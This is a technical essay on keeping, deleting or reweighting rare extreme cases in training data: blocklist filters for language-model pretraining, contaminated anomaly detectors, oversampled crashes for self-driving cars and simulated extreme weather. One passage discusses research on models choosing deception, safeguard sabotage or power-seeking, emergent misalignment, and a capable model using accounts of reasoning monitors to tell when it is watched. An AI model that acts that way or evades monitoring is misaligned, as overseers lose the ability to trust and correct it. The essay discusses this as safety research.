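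Blocklists are even cruder. The original version of C4 excluded every document that contained even one word from a list of obscene terms, which made long documents more likely to be removed. If ordinary prose contains a listed word once in every 20,000 words, a 500-word web page has about a 2.5% chance of containing one, while a 50,000-word book has about a 92% chance. Court judgments, inquiry reports and memoirs of violence are often long, and they quote people who swear.

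*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* audited that list and three other filters on sentences from the web. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. These percentages leave out every sentence that no filter flagged, so they don't give each group's overall chance of deletion. A list of slurs, by contrast, flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often than those mentioning people who are not transgender.

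Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. They most often kept a sentence because it contained practical information, and some sentences were first-hand testimony. The researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the filters' error rate on ordinary text is probably lower. All four filters also passed 2,948 sentences that a separate safety model flagged for toxicity or harmful portrayals. The researchers trained no language models on the filtered text, so the audit can't show how much these mistakes affect a model's behaviour.

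Newer classifiers that assess meaning also make odd mistakes. While choosing a safety classifier, Maini and colleagues tested one that gave a danger score of 4 out of 5 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses. The article opened with a joke about the sun, and the classifier gave self-harm and radiation exposure as its reasons. The researchers chose other models for their final filter, but they preferred deleting too much safe text to letting harmful text through. That preference is reasonable if they rewrite what they remove, but more of the safe text is lost if they don't.

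### From rude text to catastrophic behaviour

The 4chan result is a poor guide to rare extremes because toxic text is common. The researchers got their best result when about 10% of the training tokens, or more than 2 billion, came from the forum, whereas a particular kind of disaster might account for one document in a million. The smallest share of 4chan text they tried was 5%, so they have no evidence about what a trace of it would do. Results from their toy network suggest that a scarce concept stays entangled with others until the model has many examples of it. If so, leaving a few accounts of misbehaviour in the data may not make dangerous behaviour easier to control, and a developer who wants that benefit would have to add more.

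The image results suggest that a trace of unsafe data would do little harm either, because the effect depended mostly on the proportion of unsafe data. So neither experiment gives much reason to expect very rare text to greatly change the model's general tendencies. The stronger reason to keep such text is that it may be the only source of a particular fact, like the lone records in Feldman's theory.

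The published scores are also averages, so they don't rule out an increase in rare, extreme outputs. A model whose toxicity score falls from 39 to 27 may still produce something terrible once in 100,000 answers, and it might do so more often than before.

The scenarios used by Tice and colleagues come closest to catastrophic behaviour, since they cover deception, sabotage of safeguards and the pursuit of power. But the models only chose between two written options, which is much easier than carrying out a long task with real tools, something they couldn't do. Their post-training also left out the large-scale reinforcement learning that leading companies use. Such training might strengthen or erase what a model learned from stories. The researchers also tested whether accounts of good conduct protect a model from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes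 it misbehave much more widely, and found no protection.

Tripling the size of the image model left its unsafe output almost unchanged. This is mildly reassuring about scale, but it is weak evidence about language models, because a more capable language model can put what it has read to new uses. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning. A capable model might use these to work out when someone is watching, while a small model could do little with them. They suggest filtering out such text even if developers keep most other accounts of AI misbehaviour. The reason for removing it is closer to the reason for removing virology than insults, because it contains usable technical knowledge.

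## Cleaning the training data of anomaly detectors

Anomaly detectors provide the clearest justification for removing extremes from training data, unlike language models, which tend to get worse at recognising abuse when trained without abusive text. These detectors learn what normal data looks like and flag anything that differs. Banks use them to find fraud, and factories use them to find defects. If the training data contains fraud that nobody noticed, the detector learns to treat that fraud as normal.

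Contamination means unlabelled anomalies in training data assumed to be normal, and the contamination rate is their share of the records. Contamination is common even in public benchmarks. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) reports that 122 of the 259 time series in a Yahoo collection have anomalies in the part meant for training.

### Masking and swamping

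The obvious remedy is to delete the anomalies, but they distort the statistics people use to find them. Suppose a sensor takes 20 readings, of which 19 are 10 and one is 100. The 100 is 4.4 standard deviations from the mean, so a rule that flags anything beyond three will catch it. If three of the 20 readings are 100, they raise both the mean and the standard deviation. Each 100 is then only 2.4 standard deviations from the mean, and the rule flags nothing.

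This is masking, where anomalies hide one another. *Outliagnostics* (2019) defines a masked outlier as one that stands out only after another outlier is deleted. Swamping is the opposite error, where anomalies make normal records look anomalous. *Cellwise and Casewise Robust Multivariate Regression with Inference* (2026) explains how fitting a line to contaminated data can cause both. The bad records pull the line towards themselves, which leaves them closer to it than they should be and some ordinary records far from it. Limiting this pull, as the Huber loss does, can prevent both errors.

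When two tests both cause little swamping (normal records flagged as outliers), *Multiple outlier detection tests for parametric models* (2019) recommends the one with less masking (outliers missed), because the data left after deletion will be closer to clean. That makes sense if normal records are interchangeable, but it's riskier if the few swamped records are the only examples of an unusual but normal state.

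### Where to set the alarm

Anomalies in the training data can make a detector miss anomalies even if it ranks every record correctly. Suppose a detector for a factory pump gives each of 10,000 training records an anomaly score, and the 100 anomalies among them get the 100 highest scores. The engineers want few false alarms, so they set the alarm threshold at the 99.5th percentile of all the scores. Only the top 50 records exceed it, so the detector catches half of the anomalies. If the engineers first remove the anomalies and set the threshold at the 99.5th percentile of the 9,900 normal records, the detector catches all 100. It also raises false alarms on about 50 normal records, or 0.5% of them.

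Now suppose that 200 of the normal records come from cold starts, which are rare and harmless but have the highest scores of any normal records. An overzealous cleaner deletes the top 300 records, so it removes the cold starts along with the anomalies. The new threshold flags 0.5% of the remaining 9,700 records, which is about 49, and all 200 cold starts as well:

| Records used to set the threshold | Anomalies caught | False alarms | False-alarm rate |
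|---|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 of 100 | 0 | 0% |
| The 9,900 normal records | 100 of 100 | about 50 | 0.5% |
| The 9,700 left after too much cleaning | 100 of 100 | about 249 | 2.5% |

The detector now gives five times as many false alarms as the engineers intended, including one at every cold start, and the pump's operators may begin to ignore it.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, found the same pattern in real images. Their detector compares each new image with n reference images and calculates

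p = (1 + the number of reference images that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

It raises an alarm if p is no greater than the target false-alarm rate. The researchers contaminated the reference set, set the target at 1% and tried several ways of cleaning. These are averages over six datasets with 5% contamination:

| Treatment of the reference set | False-alarm rate | Anomalies caught, relative to no cleaning |
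|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Delete every anomaly (impossible in practice) | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Delete the highest-scoring 5% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the 50 highest scores by hand and delete only the anomalies | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Check 50 random images by hand and use only the normal ones | 0% | 0 |

Deleting the highest-scoring 5% removed as many images as there were anomalies, but the resulting false-alarm rate was more than three times the intended rate. The detector ranked images imperfectly, so for every anomaly that remained, a normal image with a high score was deleted. This method also caught the most anomalies, but any detector catches more when it raises more alarms.

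Checking the 50 highest scores by hand recovered most of the lost detections and kept false alarms below the target. Checking 50 random images instead left a reference set of at most 50 images. With so few, the p-value can't fall below 1/51, or about 2%, so the detector never raises an alarm. A large, slightly contaminated reference set therefore worked better than a tiny clean one.

Cleaning the reference set matters most when the contamination rate exceeds the target false-alarm rate. If the pump file contained only 40 anomalies, all of them would be among the top 50 records, and the original threshold would catch them.

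### Cleaning in rounds

So far the detector itself has stayed the same, but contamination also changes what it learns. Deep SVDD, a standard detector that Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, trains a neural network to map normal records close to a fixed centre. If d(x) is the distance of record x from the centre, training reduces

loss = the average of d(x)² over all training records

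The distance from the centre is then the anomaly score. Training also moves any anomalies in the data towards the centre, so similar anomalies will get low scores later.

Iterative cleaning tries to stop this by alternating between training and deletion. The detector scores its own training data, drops the most suspicious records, trains on the rest and scores everything again. With Deep SVDD, this changes the loss to

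loss = the average of d(x)² over the records not currently under suspicion

Yoon, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat*, used this approach on CIFAR-10 photographs with 10% contamination. The approach raised the AUC by 6.3 points over the best existing detector of its type. AUC is the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal record, so guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

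The first round of cleaning is the hardest, because the detector used to decide what to delete was trained on contaminated data. *Memory-Distilled Selection for Noise-Robust Anomaly Detection* (Safarov, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, MeDS, that starts by cutting factory photographs into patches and drawing 100 random samples, each containing 10% of the patches. It then gives each patch a first score, which is its average distance to the nearest patch in each sample. Rare defects stand out because most samples contain no close match for them. A scratch with only two close matches in the whole collection will have at least one of them in about 19% of the samples, while a normal patch with a hundred close matches will nearly always have one.

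A second network learns to reproduce these scores and then trains further on the images that seem clean, using the cut-off

threshold = median score + k × MAD

MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. A minority of extreme scores hardly affects the median or the MAD, which reduces masking. MeDS starts with k at 0, so it trains on the least suspicious half of the images, then gradually raises k to 1 to let more images back in.

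The table gives AUC on MVTecAD, a collection of factory images, as the share of defective images in the training data rises. Dinomaly is a leading detector designed for clean training data. FUN-AD is an older method designed to handle some contamination.

| Detector | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinomaly | 99.6 | 95.2 | 92.2 | 87.4 |
| Dinomaly with MeDS | 99.4 | 99.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |
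| FUN-AD | 81.9 | 95.5 | 96.1 | 97.7 |

The drop in Dinomaly's score is probably larger than a factory would experience, because the defective training images were also in the test set, so Dinomaly had to detect the same images it had learned as normal. But contamination also does harm when the test set has no exact copies of the training anomalies. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Outlier Exposure for Anomaly Detection with Contaminated Data*, altered the anomalies with random noise before adding them to MVTecAD's training data. Their detector's AUC still fell from 97.4% to 94.2% with 10% contamination and to 89.4% with 20%.

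Cleaning can make detection worse when there is little to remove. On VisA, another collection of factory images, MeDS lowered Dinomaly's AUC on clean data from 98.5% to 97.5%. Dinomaly did about equally well with and without MeDS at 2% contamination, and better with it at 5%. FUN-AD did worst on clean data because it looks for anomalies even when there are none and discards useful normal images.

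Masakuna, Yacine and colleagues (2026), in *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection*, train an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record and then rebuilds it. During the first ten rounds of training, they track how closely each rebuilt record matches the original and delete records whose match fluctuates unusually. This improved F1 by 11.2% on average across ten datasets and several types of detector, but the method had trouble telling anomalies from normal records above about 23% contamination. It kept at least 90% of the normal records, but deleted some even from uncontaminated data.

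Losing up to 10% of the normal records may be harmless if they resemble the rest. But if the lost records are the 10% with the highest anomaly scores, and engineers then set the threshold to flag 0.5% of what remains, the false-alarm rate rises to about 10.5%. Masakuna and colleagues avoid this by setting thresholds on separate data. They accept that rare cases may sometimes be useful, but design their method on the assumption that anomalies in training data are harmful noise.

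### Rare products and rare defects

A factory may make thousands of one product and only a handful of another. A program that looks for scarce patterns can confuse normal images of the rare product with defects in the common one. Jung, Park and colleagues (2025), in *TailedCore*, tested cleaning in this situation. They changed MVTecAD so that nine of its 15 product types had only four training images each, all normal. They added defective images of the other six types until these made up 10% of the training data.

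| Method | AUC on rare products | AUC on common products |
|---|---|---|
| PatchCore (no cleaning) | 92.2 | 71.2 |
| SoftPatch (deletes the 15% of patches that look most unusual) | 67.7 | 97.5 |
| TailedCore | 95.8 | 95.3 |

SoftPatch removed the defects but also most of the patches from the rare products, so it no longer worked well on those products. The average over all products fell from 83.8% without cleaning to 79.6% with SoftPatch.

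TailedCore cleans the data the same way and then puts the rare products back. To find them, it summarises each image as a whole and estimates how many others show the same product. A scratch changes only a small part of the picture, so a scratched bottle still looks like the other bottles, while a rare product has few close neighbours. This works well as long as all images of rare products are normal, as Jung and colleagues assume. If one of a product's four images shows a defect, TailedCore will put that image back too.

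Cleaners for other kinds of data make similar mistakes. *LogPurge* (2025) tested a cleaner called FINE on computer logs and found that the data it kept was 96% pure, but that it had discarded roughly three-quarters of the normal logs. *Machine learning approaches for automatic cleaning of investigative drilling data* (2025) found that a common rule based on the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the values, deleted readings that reflected real changes in the rock. The Isolation Forest method did much better, catching 23 of 28 anomalies and wrongly flagging 4 of 162 normal readings.

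*Unmasking Removal-Budget Confounding* examined the clean photographs that an automatic cleaner had wrongly deleted from CIFAR-10. When 5% of the data was corrupt, 53% of these photographs were among the hardest fifth to classify, compared with 74% at 10% corruption and 12% at 20%. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, because the cleaner uses a similar measure of difficulty to decide what to delete. Still, the results suggest that an engineer with fairly clean data has more reason to check the deleted records for unusual but valid ones than one with heavily corrupted data.

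### Training on the anomalies

Deletion also wastes information, because known anomalies can teach a detector where normal data ends. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, add outliers to the training data on purpose and tell the model that they are outliers. The training loss is

loss = ordinary loss on normal data + λ × outlier loss on a separate set of outliers

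where λ sets how much the outliers count. For an image classifier, the outlier loss is lowest when the model gives every class the same probability. The classifier thus learns to be unsure about unfamiliar images, and its uncertainty serves as the anomaly score.

Before outlier exposure, a CIFAR-10 classifier that caught 95% of outliers also raised false alarms on 34.9% of normal images. Outlier exposure cut this to 9.5%. The test outliers came from different sources than the training outliers. For instance, a classifier of house numbers trained with ordinary photographs as outliers could also detect emojis. Variety in the training outliers seems to matter. When they were normal images distorted with noise, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else.

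Outlier exposure needs outliers that someone has already identified. Qiu and colleagues adapt it to contaminated data, where the anomalies are present but unlabelled. Their method, latent outlier exposure, guesses which records are anomalies and uses

loss = the sum of the normal loss over presumed normal records + the sum of the anomaly loss over presumed anomalies

With Deep SVDD, the normal loss is d(x)² and the anomaly loss is 1/d(x)², so training pulls presumed normal records towards the centre and pushes presumed anomalies away. After each update, the method ranks the records by normal loss minus anomaly loss and labels the top few per cent as anomalies. The user must choose that percentage in advance. In a test on CIFAR-10, setting it five points off lowered the AUC by at most 1.4%.

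A soft version allows for wrong guesses by giving each suspect half of the normal loss and half of the anomaly loss. Qiu and colleagues compared both versions with ignoring the contamination and with deleting suspects in rounds, as Yoon and colleagues do. The figures are AUC, and the columns give the contamination rate:

| Treatment of suspects | Photographs, 10% | Video, 10% | Video, 20% | Video, 30% |
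|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the problem | 91.3 | 85.2 | 76.0 | 66.6 |
| Delete | 93.5 | 82.7 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Label as anomalies | 94.9 | 82.3 | 59.6 | 56.8 |
| Half and half | 94.9 | 86.8 | 79.2 | 71.5 |

On photographs, labelling suspected anomalies was better than deleting them and came close to the detector's 95.7% with clean data. On surveillance video, labelling was the worst choice at every contamination rate. Wrong guesses probably explain this, since deleting a normal frame loses one example, while labelling it as an anomaly trains the detector to raise alarms at normal scenes. At 10% and 20% contamination, deletion was also worse than doing nothing. The soft version did best throughout the video test.

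Contamination can even become useful when the anomalies in it are labelled well. *IMPACT* (2026) estimates how each training record affects the model, uses this to find likely anomalies and relabels them. As the contamination rate rose from 2% to 10%, other methods got steadily worse, but IMPACT improved on two of the datasets, presumably because it had more anomalies to learn from. *Serial-OE* (2025), which detects faulty machines by their sound, suggests that correctly identifying the contaminating anomalies and training on them could raise its score by nearly 5%.

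If experts have confirmed a few anomalies, the detector doesn't have to guess. Deep SAD, the method that Ruff and colleagues introduce, extends Deep SVDD to use such labels:

loss = [the sum of d(x)² over unlabelled records + η × (the sum of d(x)² over known normal records + the sum of 1/d(x)² over known anomalies)] / the total number of records

Here η sets the weight of the labelled records, and η = 1 worked well in the paper's experiments. A known anomaly adds 4 to the sum at a distance of 0.5 from the centre but only 0.25 at a distance of 2, so training moves it outwards. The network still learns what is normal from the unlabelled records.

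### Keeping anomalies in a separate file

These results support taking anomalies out of the normal training set but keeping them as labelled examples and test cases. For the pump, the engineers would move the 100 anomalies to a separate file, use some in training with a method like Deep SAD, and save the rest for testing. The cold starts would stay in the normal set. If nobody can tell whether a record is normal or anomalous, the video results favour the half-and-half treatment over a firm label, and the results of Bashari and colleagues suggest having a person check the highest scores first.

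The rule is least reliable for new kinds of anomaly. Two normal records usually have a lot in common, but records of a leaking seal and a failing bearing may share nothing except that neither is normal. Ruff and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier trained to separate normal records from known anomalies learns to recognise only anomalies like those it has seen. *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024) demonstrates this with coloured digits. A classifier trained with outlier exposure had an AUC of 98%, while one trained on a limited selection of the real anomalies had an AUC of 75%.

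Training a detector on labelled anomalies can also make it worse at finding other kinds of anomaly. Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared detectors trained with and without labelled anomalies at the same false-alarm rate. The labels improved detection of some kinds of anomaly and worsened it for others. In an invented example, a detector's scores for normal data follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so a threshold of 1.64 gives 5% false alarms. Leaks and bearing failures both score 3 on average, with the same spread, and the detector catches 91% of each. Training it on labelled leaks raises their average score to 5 but lowers the average for bearing failures to 1.5. The detector now catches almost every leak but only 44% of bearing failures.

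If the engineers' test file contains only leaks, they will see an improvement from 91% to nearly 100%. To find the problem, they have to leave one whole kind of anomaly out of training, test on it, and repeat this for each known kind. If the labels reduce detection of the missing kind, the engineers could run a second detector, trained only on normal data, alongside the first, though this would produce more false alarms. *The Selection Rule Decides the Winner* (2026) argues that a detector with labels for one class of anomaly can recognise an unseen class only by its departure from normality, and so focuses on modelling normal data. That makes it more important for the set of normal records to be clean and complete, including the cold starts.

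## Adding rare dangerous cases by weighting, simulation and near misses

A team that deletes no training data may still have too few rare cases. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) gives the average crash rate for American drivers as about 1.9 per million miles. A million-mile log of such driving contains about two crashes, too few to represent the many ways a car can crash. The team can give those two crashes more weight in training, add near misses, or simulate more crashes.

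### The curse of rarity

Collecting data from more miles of driving helps less than one might expect. In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Liu and Feng argue that most driving records contain almost no information about crashes but still add noise to training, a problem they call the curse of rarity.

Suppose 1 record in 1,000 is critical, meaning it contains useful information about crashes. Each critical record has a gradient of +1, and each ordinary record has a gradient of +1 or −1 with equal probability. The ordinary gradients cancel out on average, so the true average gradient is 0.001. With n records in a batch, the estimate has a typical error of about 1/√n, so the batch needs a million records for the error to be as small as the true average. Setting every ordinary record's gradient to zero reduces the typical error to about √(0.001/n), so 1,000 records are enough.

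Liu and Feng prove a general version:

variance using all records ≥ (1/ρ) × variance using only the critical records

where ρ is the share of records that are critical. If that share is one in a million, the noise is at least a million times greater.

The proof assumes that ordinary records have an average gradient of exactly zero, and that their squared gradients are as large as those of critical records. Liu and Feng think the second assumption is reasonable early in training, while the network's parameters are still close to random. The zero-average assumption is plausible if the only goal is to reduce crashes. But a car also has to learn from ordinary driving to stay in its lane and to expect most pedestrians on the pavement not to step into the road. So the theorem is a good reason to emphasise critical records, but it gives little support for discarding all the others.

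A model can also lose what it learned from rare cases as training continues. In *How does an AI Weather Model Learn to Forecast Extreme Weather?*, Baiman, Barnes and Mahesh (2025) saved every checkpoint of a weather model and examined nine extreme events. The model learned heatwaves much as it learned ordinary days, but it seems to have learned information about tropical cyclones and later lost it. They suggest bringing back information from earlier checkpoints, and have initial evidence that this helps.

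### Raising crashes from 0.1% to 10%

The simplest remedy is oversampling, which means drawing the rare scenes more often than they occur. To recover the true average, the team then gives each scene an importance weight, its share of real driving divided by its share of the training sample:

| Scenes | Share of real driving | Share of training sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 0.1% | 10% | 0.01 |
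| Ordinary driving | 99.9% | 90% | 1.11 |

Suppose the model's loss is 50 on every crash scene and 1 on every ordinary one. In real driving, the average loss is 0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 50 = 1.049. In the oversampled data it is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 50 = 5.9. With the weights, it is 0.9 × 1.11 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.01 × 50, which is 1.049 again.

Oversampling crashes gives a steadier estimate of how much they add to the loss. A batch of 1,000 scenes from real driving contains one crash on average, and 37% of such batches contain none, so the estimate is typically wrong by about 100%. An oversampled batch contains about 100 crashes, which reduces the typical error to about 9%.

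That calculation assumes 100 different crashes. If a log of a million scenes contains 1,000 crash scenes, reaching 10% without dropping any ordinary driving means using each crash scene about 111 times. This adds no new crashes, and the network may memorise the ones it has. The alternative is to use each crash scene once per pass through the data, with only 9,000 ordinary scenes drawn afresh each time, as in RCAP.

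### Leaving the weights uncorrected

With the weights in place, crashes still make up only about 5% of the loss in this example, so a model with limited capacity may continue to fit them poorly. The team can leave out the weights to train the model as if crashes made up 10% of driving.

The cost is that the model overestimates danger. Its odds of a crash are too high by a factor of (10/0.1) ÷ (90/99.9) = 111:

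| True chance of a crash | Chance learned from the uncorrected sample |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.1% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1% | 52.9% |
| 10% | 92.5% |

A car that brakes whenever the learned chance exceeds 50% will brake whenever the true chance exceeds about 0.9%. This is the right rule if failing to brake before a crash is 111 times as bad as braking needlessly. The car isn't cautious enough if it is 10,000 times as bad, and is too cautious if it is only 20 times as bad. Choosing 10% as the share of crashes therefore also sets how bad failing to brake is assumed to be relative to braking needlessly, usually without anyone discussing it.

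When a system estimates risk before deciding what to do, it is clearer to use the weights to correct the estimate and account for the harm of a crash in the decision. Leaving the weights out makes more sense for a policy that goes straight from camera images to steering, because it has no separate decision step where that harm could be included. In either case, a team that oversamples crashes and also sets a large crash penalty may be counting the danger twice.

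Liu and Feng warn that a self-driving car becomes too cautious if it overestimates how often other drivers do something dangerous, and fails unexpectedly if it underestimates this. Excessive caution can also be dangerous, because the driver behind may not expect the car to brake.

Giving one kind of extreme more influence on training can also make a model worse at reproducing another. In *Extreme events and statistics in an AI emulator*, Kwa, Perkins and colleagues (2026) trained a model to add fine detail to coarse simulated weather. In strong storms, rainfall can be ten times as many standard deviations from its mean as wind or pressure, so it could dominate the loss. A single network trained on everything couldn't produce the strongest winds. The researchers split the work between two networks and, in one, cut rainfall's weight to a fifth. These and other changes to the training helped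 the model match the reference simulation's rain and near-surface winds up to the 99.9999th percentile, which only one value in a million exceeds.

### Deleting the ordinary driving

Feng and colleagues addressed the curse of rarity by deleting the ordinary records from their training data. They were training simulated traffic to expose a self-driving car's faults, not training the car itself to drive.

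In their first experiment, a neural network controlled the eight vehicles nearest to the car and received a reward of 20 for each crash it caused. At each time step, the software estimated whether a crash was possible within a short time, such as a second. It dropped the steps where no crash was possible and joined the rest together, so that the reward for a crash passed back only through critical steps. This removed 80.5% of the runs completely and 99.3% of all time steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress, while the version trained on the remaining 0.7% learned to cause crashes.

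The second experiment used this method to measure how often the car crashes. Most of the simulated traffic drove normally, but at selected moments a selected vehicle made a dangerous manoeuvre. On a 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the car crashed in about 1 run in 300, compared with about 1 in 6 million in natural traffic. The raw rate was therefore about 20,000 times too high. To correct it, the researchers gave each crash the weight

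probability of the run in natural traffic / probability of the run in the hostile traffic

The corrected rate matched the rate in natural traffic to within the precision of the test. Reaching that precision took about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million. The researchers also drove a real Lincoln among virtual vehicles on two test tracks. On one track, 156 tests replaced more than 20 million, and on the other, 117 tests did the same.

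Weighting can't correct for crashes that the hostile traffic never produces. The experiments varied vehicles and road layouts but not the weather, so they can't be used to estimate the rate of crashes on ice. Producing more crashes also doesn't guarantee a better estimate. When the researchers let the network collect its own training data as it improved, it caused many more crashes, but the corrected crash rate was too low.

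How much this filter removes depends on the size of the unit it selects. About 96% of 400-metre runs contained nothing critical, compared with only 9% of 25-kilometre trips. A team that selects whole trips containing danger would therefore keep nearly all its long trips, even though 99.8% of the individual time steps in them were uncritical.

Short clips can leave out the event that set up a crash. In one simulated crash, a vehicle cut in and forced the car to brake, and 2.8 seconds later another vehicle changed lanes and collided with the car. None of the 28 time steps in between was critical. A clip of the last two seconds would show the collision but not the cut-in.

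*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) still describes critical events on real roads as rare and expensive to collect. It proposes guiding simulated training with risk fields, which give the car feedback on danger throughout a run.

### Do near misses have the same causes as crashes?

Near misses are the obvious substitute for accidents because they happen more often and hurt nobody. Liu and Feng think a set of critical records should include near misses anyway, since they show actions that prevented an accident.

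Using near misses instead of crashes requires a stronger assumption, which safety researchers call the common-cause hypothesis: the two have the same causes and differ mainly in luck. In one of Feng and colleagues' simulated crashes, a vehicle cut in front of the car, which swerved into the next lane to avoid it and hit a vehicle there. Had that lane been empty, the same cause would have produced a near miss, as the hypothesis predicts. But a model trained only on near misses would have examples only of swerves that succeeded, and could learn that swerving is safe. It needs some examples of failed swerves to learn to check the next lane first.

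Other crashes may produce hardly any near misses. Take an invented fleet with these records:

| Cause | Near misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle ahead brakes suddenly | 900 | 4 |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 95 | 2 |
| The car fails to detect a pedestrian | 5 | 4 |

The third cause accounts for 40% of the crashes but only 0.5% of the near misses. If the car doesn't detect the pedestrian, it doesn't brake, so the pedestrian escapes only by luck or quick reactions. The software that flags near misses may also fail to record the escape, because it often relies on the same sensors.

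The fleet's engineers could weight each near miss by the number of crashes per near miss for its cause. A near miss with an undetected pedestrian would then count 180 times as much as one involving sudden braking (4/5 compared with 4/900). This corrects the proportions, but the model still has only five near misses with undetected pedestrians to learn from. The fleet also needs crash records to calculate the weights.

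A team can test the hypothesis on its own data by training a model on near misses and checking, for each cause, whether it anticipates crashes held back from training. Feng and colleagues showed that their weighted near misses matched those in natural traffic on measures such as the gap between bumpers and the time left before a collision, but they left training on the near misses to future work. Those measures show how close an event came to a crash, but not necessarily what caused the event.

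### Are five storms enough?

A physics-based simulation can produce a storm stronger than any in a weather model's archive. Smart Cities Dive carried an announcement from the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) that as few as five simulated extremes can substantially improve an AI model's ability to predict unprecedented events.

The announcement doesn't name an experiment that produced the number. It promotes a SIAM News article by Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, which describes their cyclone deletion test but doesn't mention five cases. The article mentions rare-event sampling only briefly, as a promising approach. The closest scientific statement is Hassanzadeh's abstract for a 2026 talk, *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, which reports, without giving figures, that "just a few samples" from a physics-based model can be enough for retraining.

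The claim is plausible. Retraining starts from a model that already forecasts ordinary weather, and in the deletion test, models learned a good deal about one ocean's hurricanes from another's. Five storms may also provide more data than it seems, since a five-day storm supplies 20 snapshots at six-hour intervals. But a convincing test would also have to check that the retrained model doesn't become overcautious and forecast ordinary storms as extreme ones.

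Training on real data already works fairly well for cyclones within the historical range. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* tested recent probabilistic models on 178 cyclones, and both operational AI models had a larger relative advantage over the leading physics-based system near cyclones than globally. So simulated storms are probably most useful for events outside the historical range.

### Finding a 10,000-year heatwave

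Simulating such events by brute force takes a lot of computation. Studying a heatwave that happens once in 10,000 years would require running a climate model for at least 100,000 simulated years. Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, reduced the computation needed by concentrating on runs that were heading for extreme heat.

The researchers started 400 runs of PlaSim, a fairly simple climate model, on 2 July and looked for a heatwave in the week from 1 August. At set times, an AI emulator, a fast neural network trained on 100 years of PlaSim's output, forecast how each run would develop. The algorithm copied the runs that looked likely to produce a heatwave and stopped some of the others. It also tracked probabilities, so if it split a run that represented 1/400 of the total into four, each copy represented 1/1,600. These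 are importance weights again, and they let the researchers calculate how rare each heatwave really was.

They checked the results against 50,000 ordinary runs. A return period is the average time between events at least as extreme as a given one:

| Method | Runs | Estimates of return periods |
|---|---|---|
| PlaSim alone | 400 | Accurate up to about 50 years |
| Sampling guided by the current temperature | 400 | Level off after about 100 years |
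| Sampling guided by the AI emulator | 400 | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
| AI emulator alone | 50,000 | Wrong even for events a decade or so apart |

The second method failed because today's temperature is a poor predictor of a sudden heatwave weeks later, and its results falsely suggested an upper limit on the heat. Extreme value theory, which extrapolates a curve from the hottest cases on record, gave uncertainty ranges that contained the right answers, but they were up to four times as wide. It also doesn't produce weather maps to train on.

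The emulator was unreliable on its own but still useful as a guide, because it only ranked the runs while PlaSim simulated all the weather in them. A bad ranking wastes computing time but doesn't put false weather into the results. PlaSim's own errors remain, though, and the researchers didn't test whether its rare heatwaves resemble real ones. *Solving the lack of data issue for machine learning* (Lancelin, Bouchet and colleagues, 2026) proposes combining climate models with historical observations to get more realistic probabilities. Wikner told the University of Chicago that the method could also generate training data for better AI models.

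Emulators may become good enough to generate extremes. In *Can AI Climate Emulators Quantify the Statistics of the Rarest Unseen Weather*, Wikner, Lancelin and colleagues (2026) trained two emulators on 100 simulated years and compared their output with another 92,000 simulated years. Both produced heatwaves far rarer than a century of training data would contain, with realistic weather patterns, so AI models can extrapolate to some extremes. But they often got the frequency of extremes wrong. One emulator consistently made extremes too mild, and neither included soil moisture, which affects summer heat. A simple correction to the mean and standard deviation made the emulators more accurate than extreme value theory.

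### Storms made to order

A simulated event can be unrealistic, or it can be realistic but far rarer in reality than in the training data. *Physics-Informed Diffusion Model for Generating Synthetic Extreme Rare Weather Events Data* (2026) proposes generating satellite images of rapidly strengthening cyclones, and warns that images that break the laws of physics would confuse any model trained on them.

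Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, show how hard it can be to judge a synthetic storm. They took the weather two days before Hurricane Fiona reached Canada in 2022 and used gradient descent to find small changes that would send the storm into the east coast of the United States, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The resulting storm had a central pressure of 919 hPa, much lower than Sandy's 940 hPa.

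The storm's strength depended on how heavily the researchers penalised large changes to the starting weather. Its pressure was 896 hPa with no penalty and 950 hPa with ten times the standard penalty. The model's grid was also too coarse to represent a hurricane's core. Its ordinary forecast gave Fiona a pressure of about 985 hPa for most of the period, when the real figure was 930 to 935 hPa.

Hakim and Agrawal then made 1,000 random changes of similar size to the starting weather, and none produced anything close to their storm. They point out that the method gives no probability for it. Such a storm may still be useful for emergency planners, who need to know what could happen. It is harder to use in training, because a team can't calculate its importance weight without a probability. If the team adds 100 such storms, it can't tell how much it has exaggerated the danger.

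A simulation also tends to become less reliable the further ahead it runs, as with PROCO's synthetic violations for robots.

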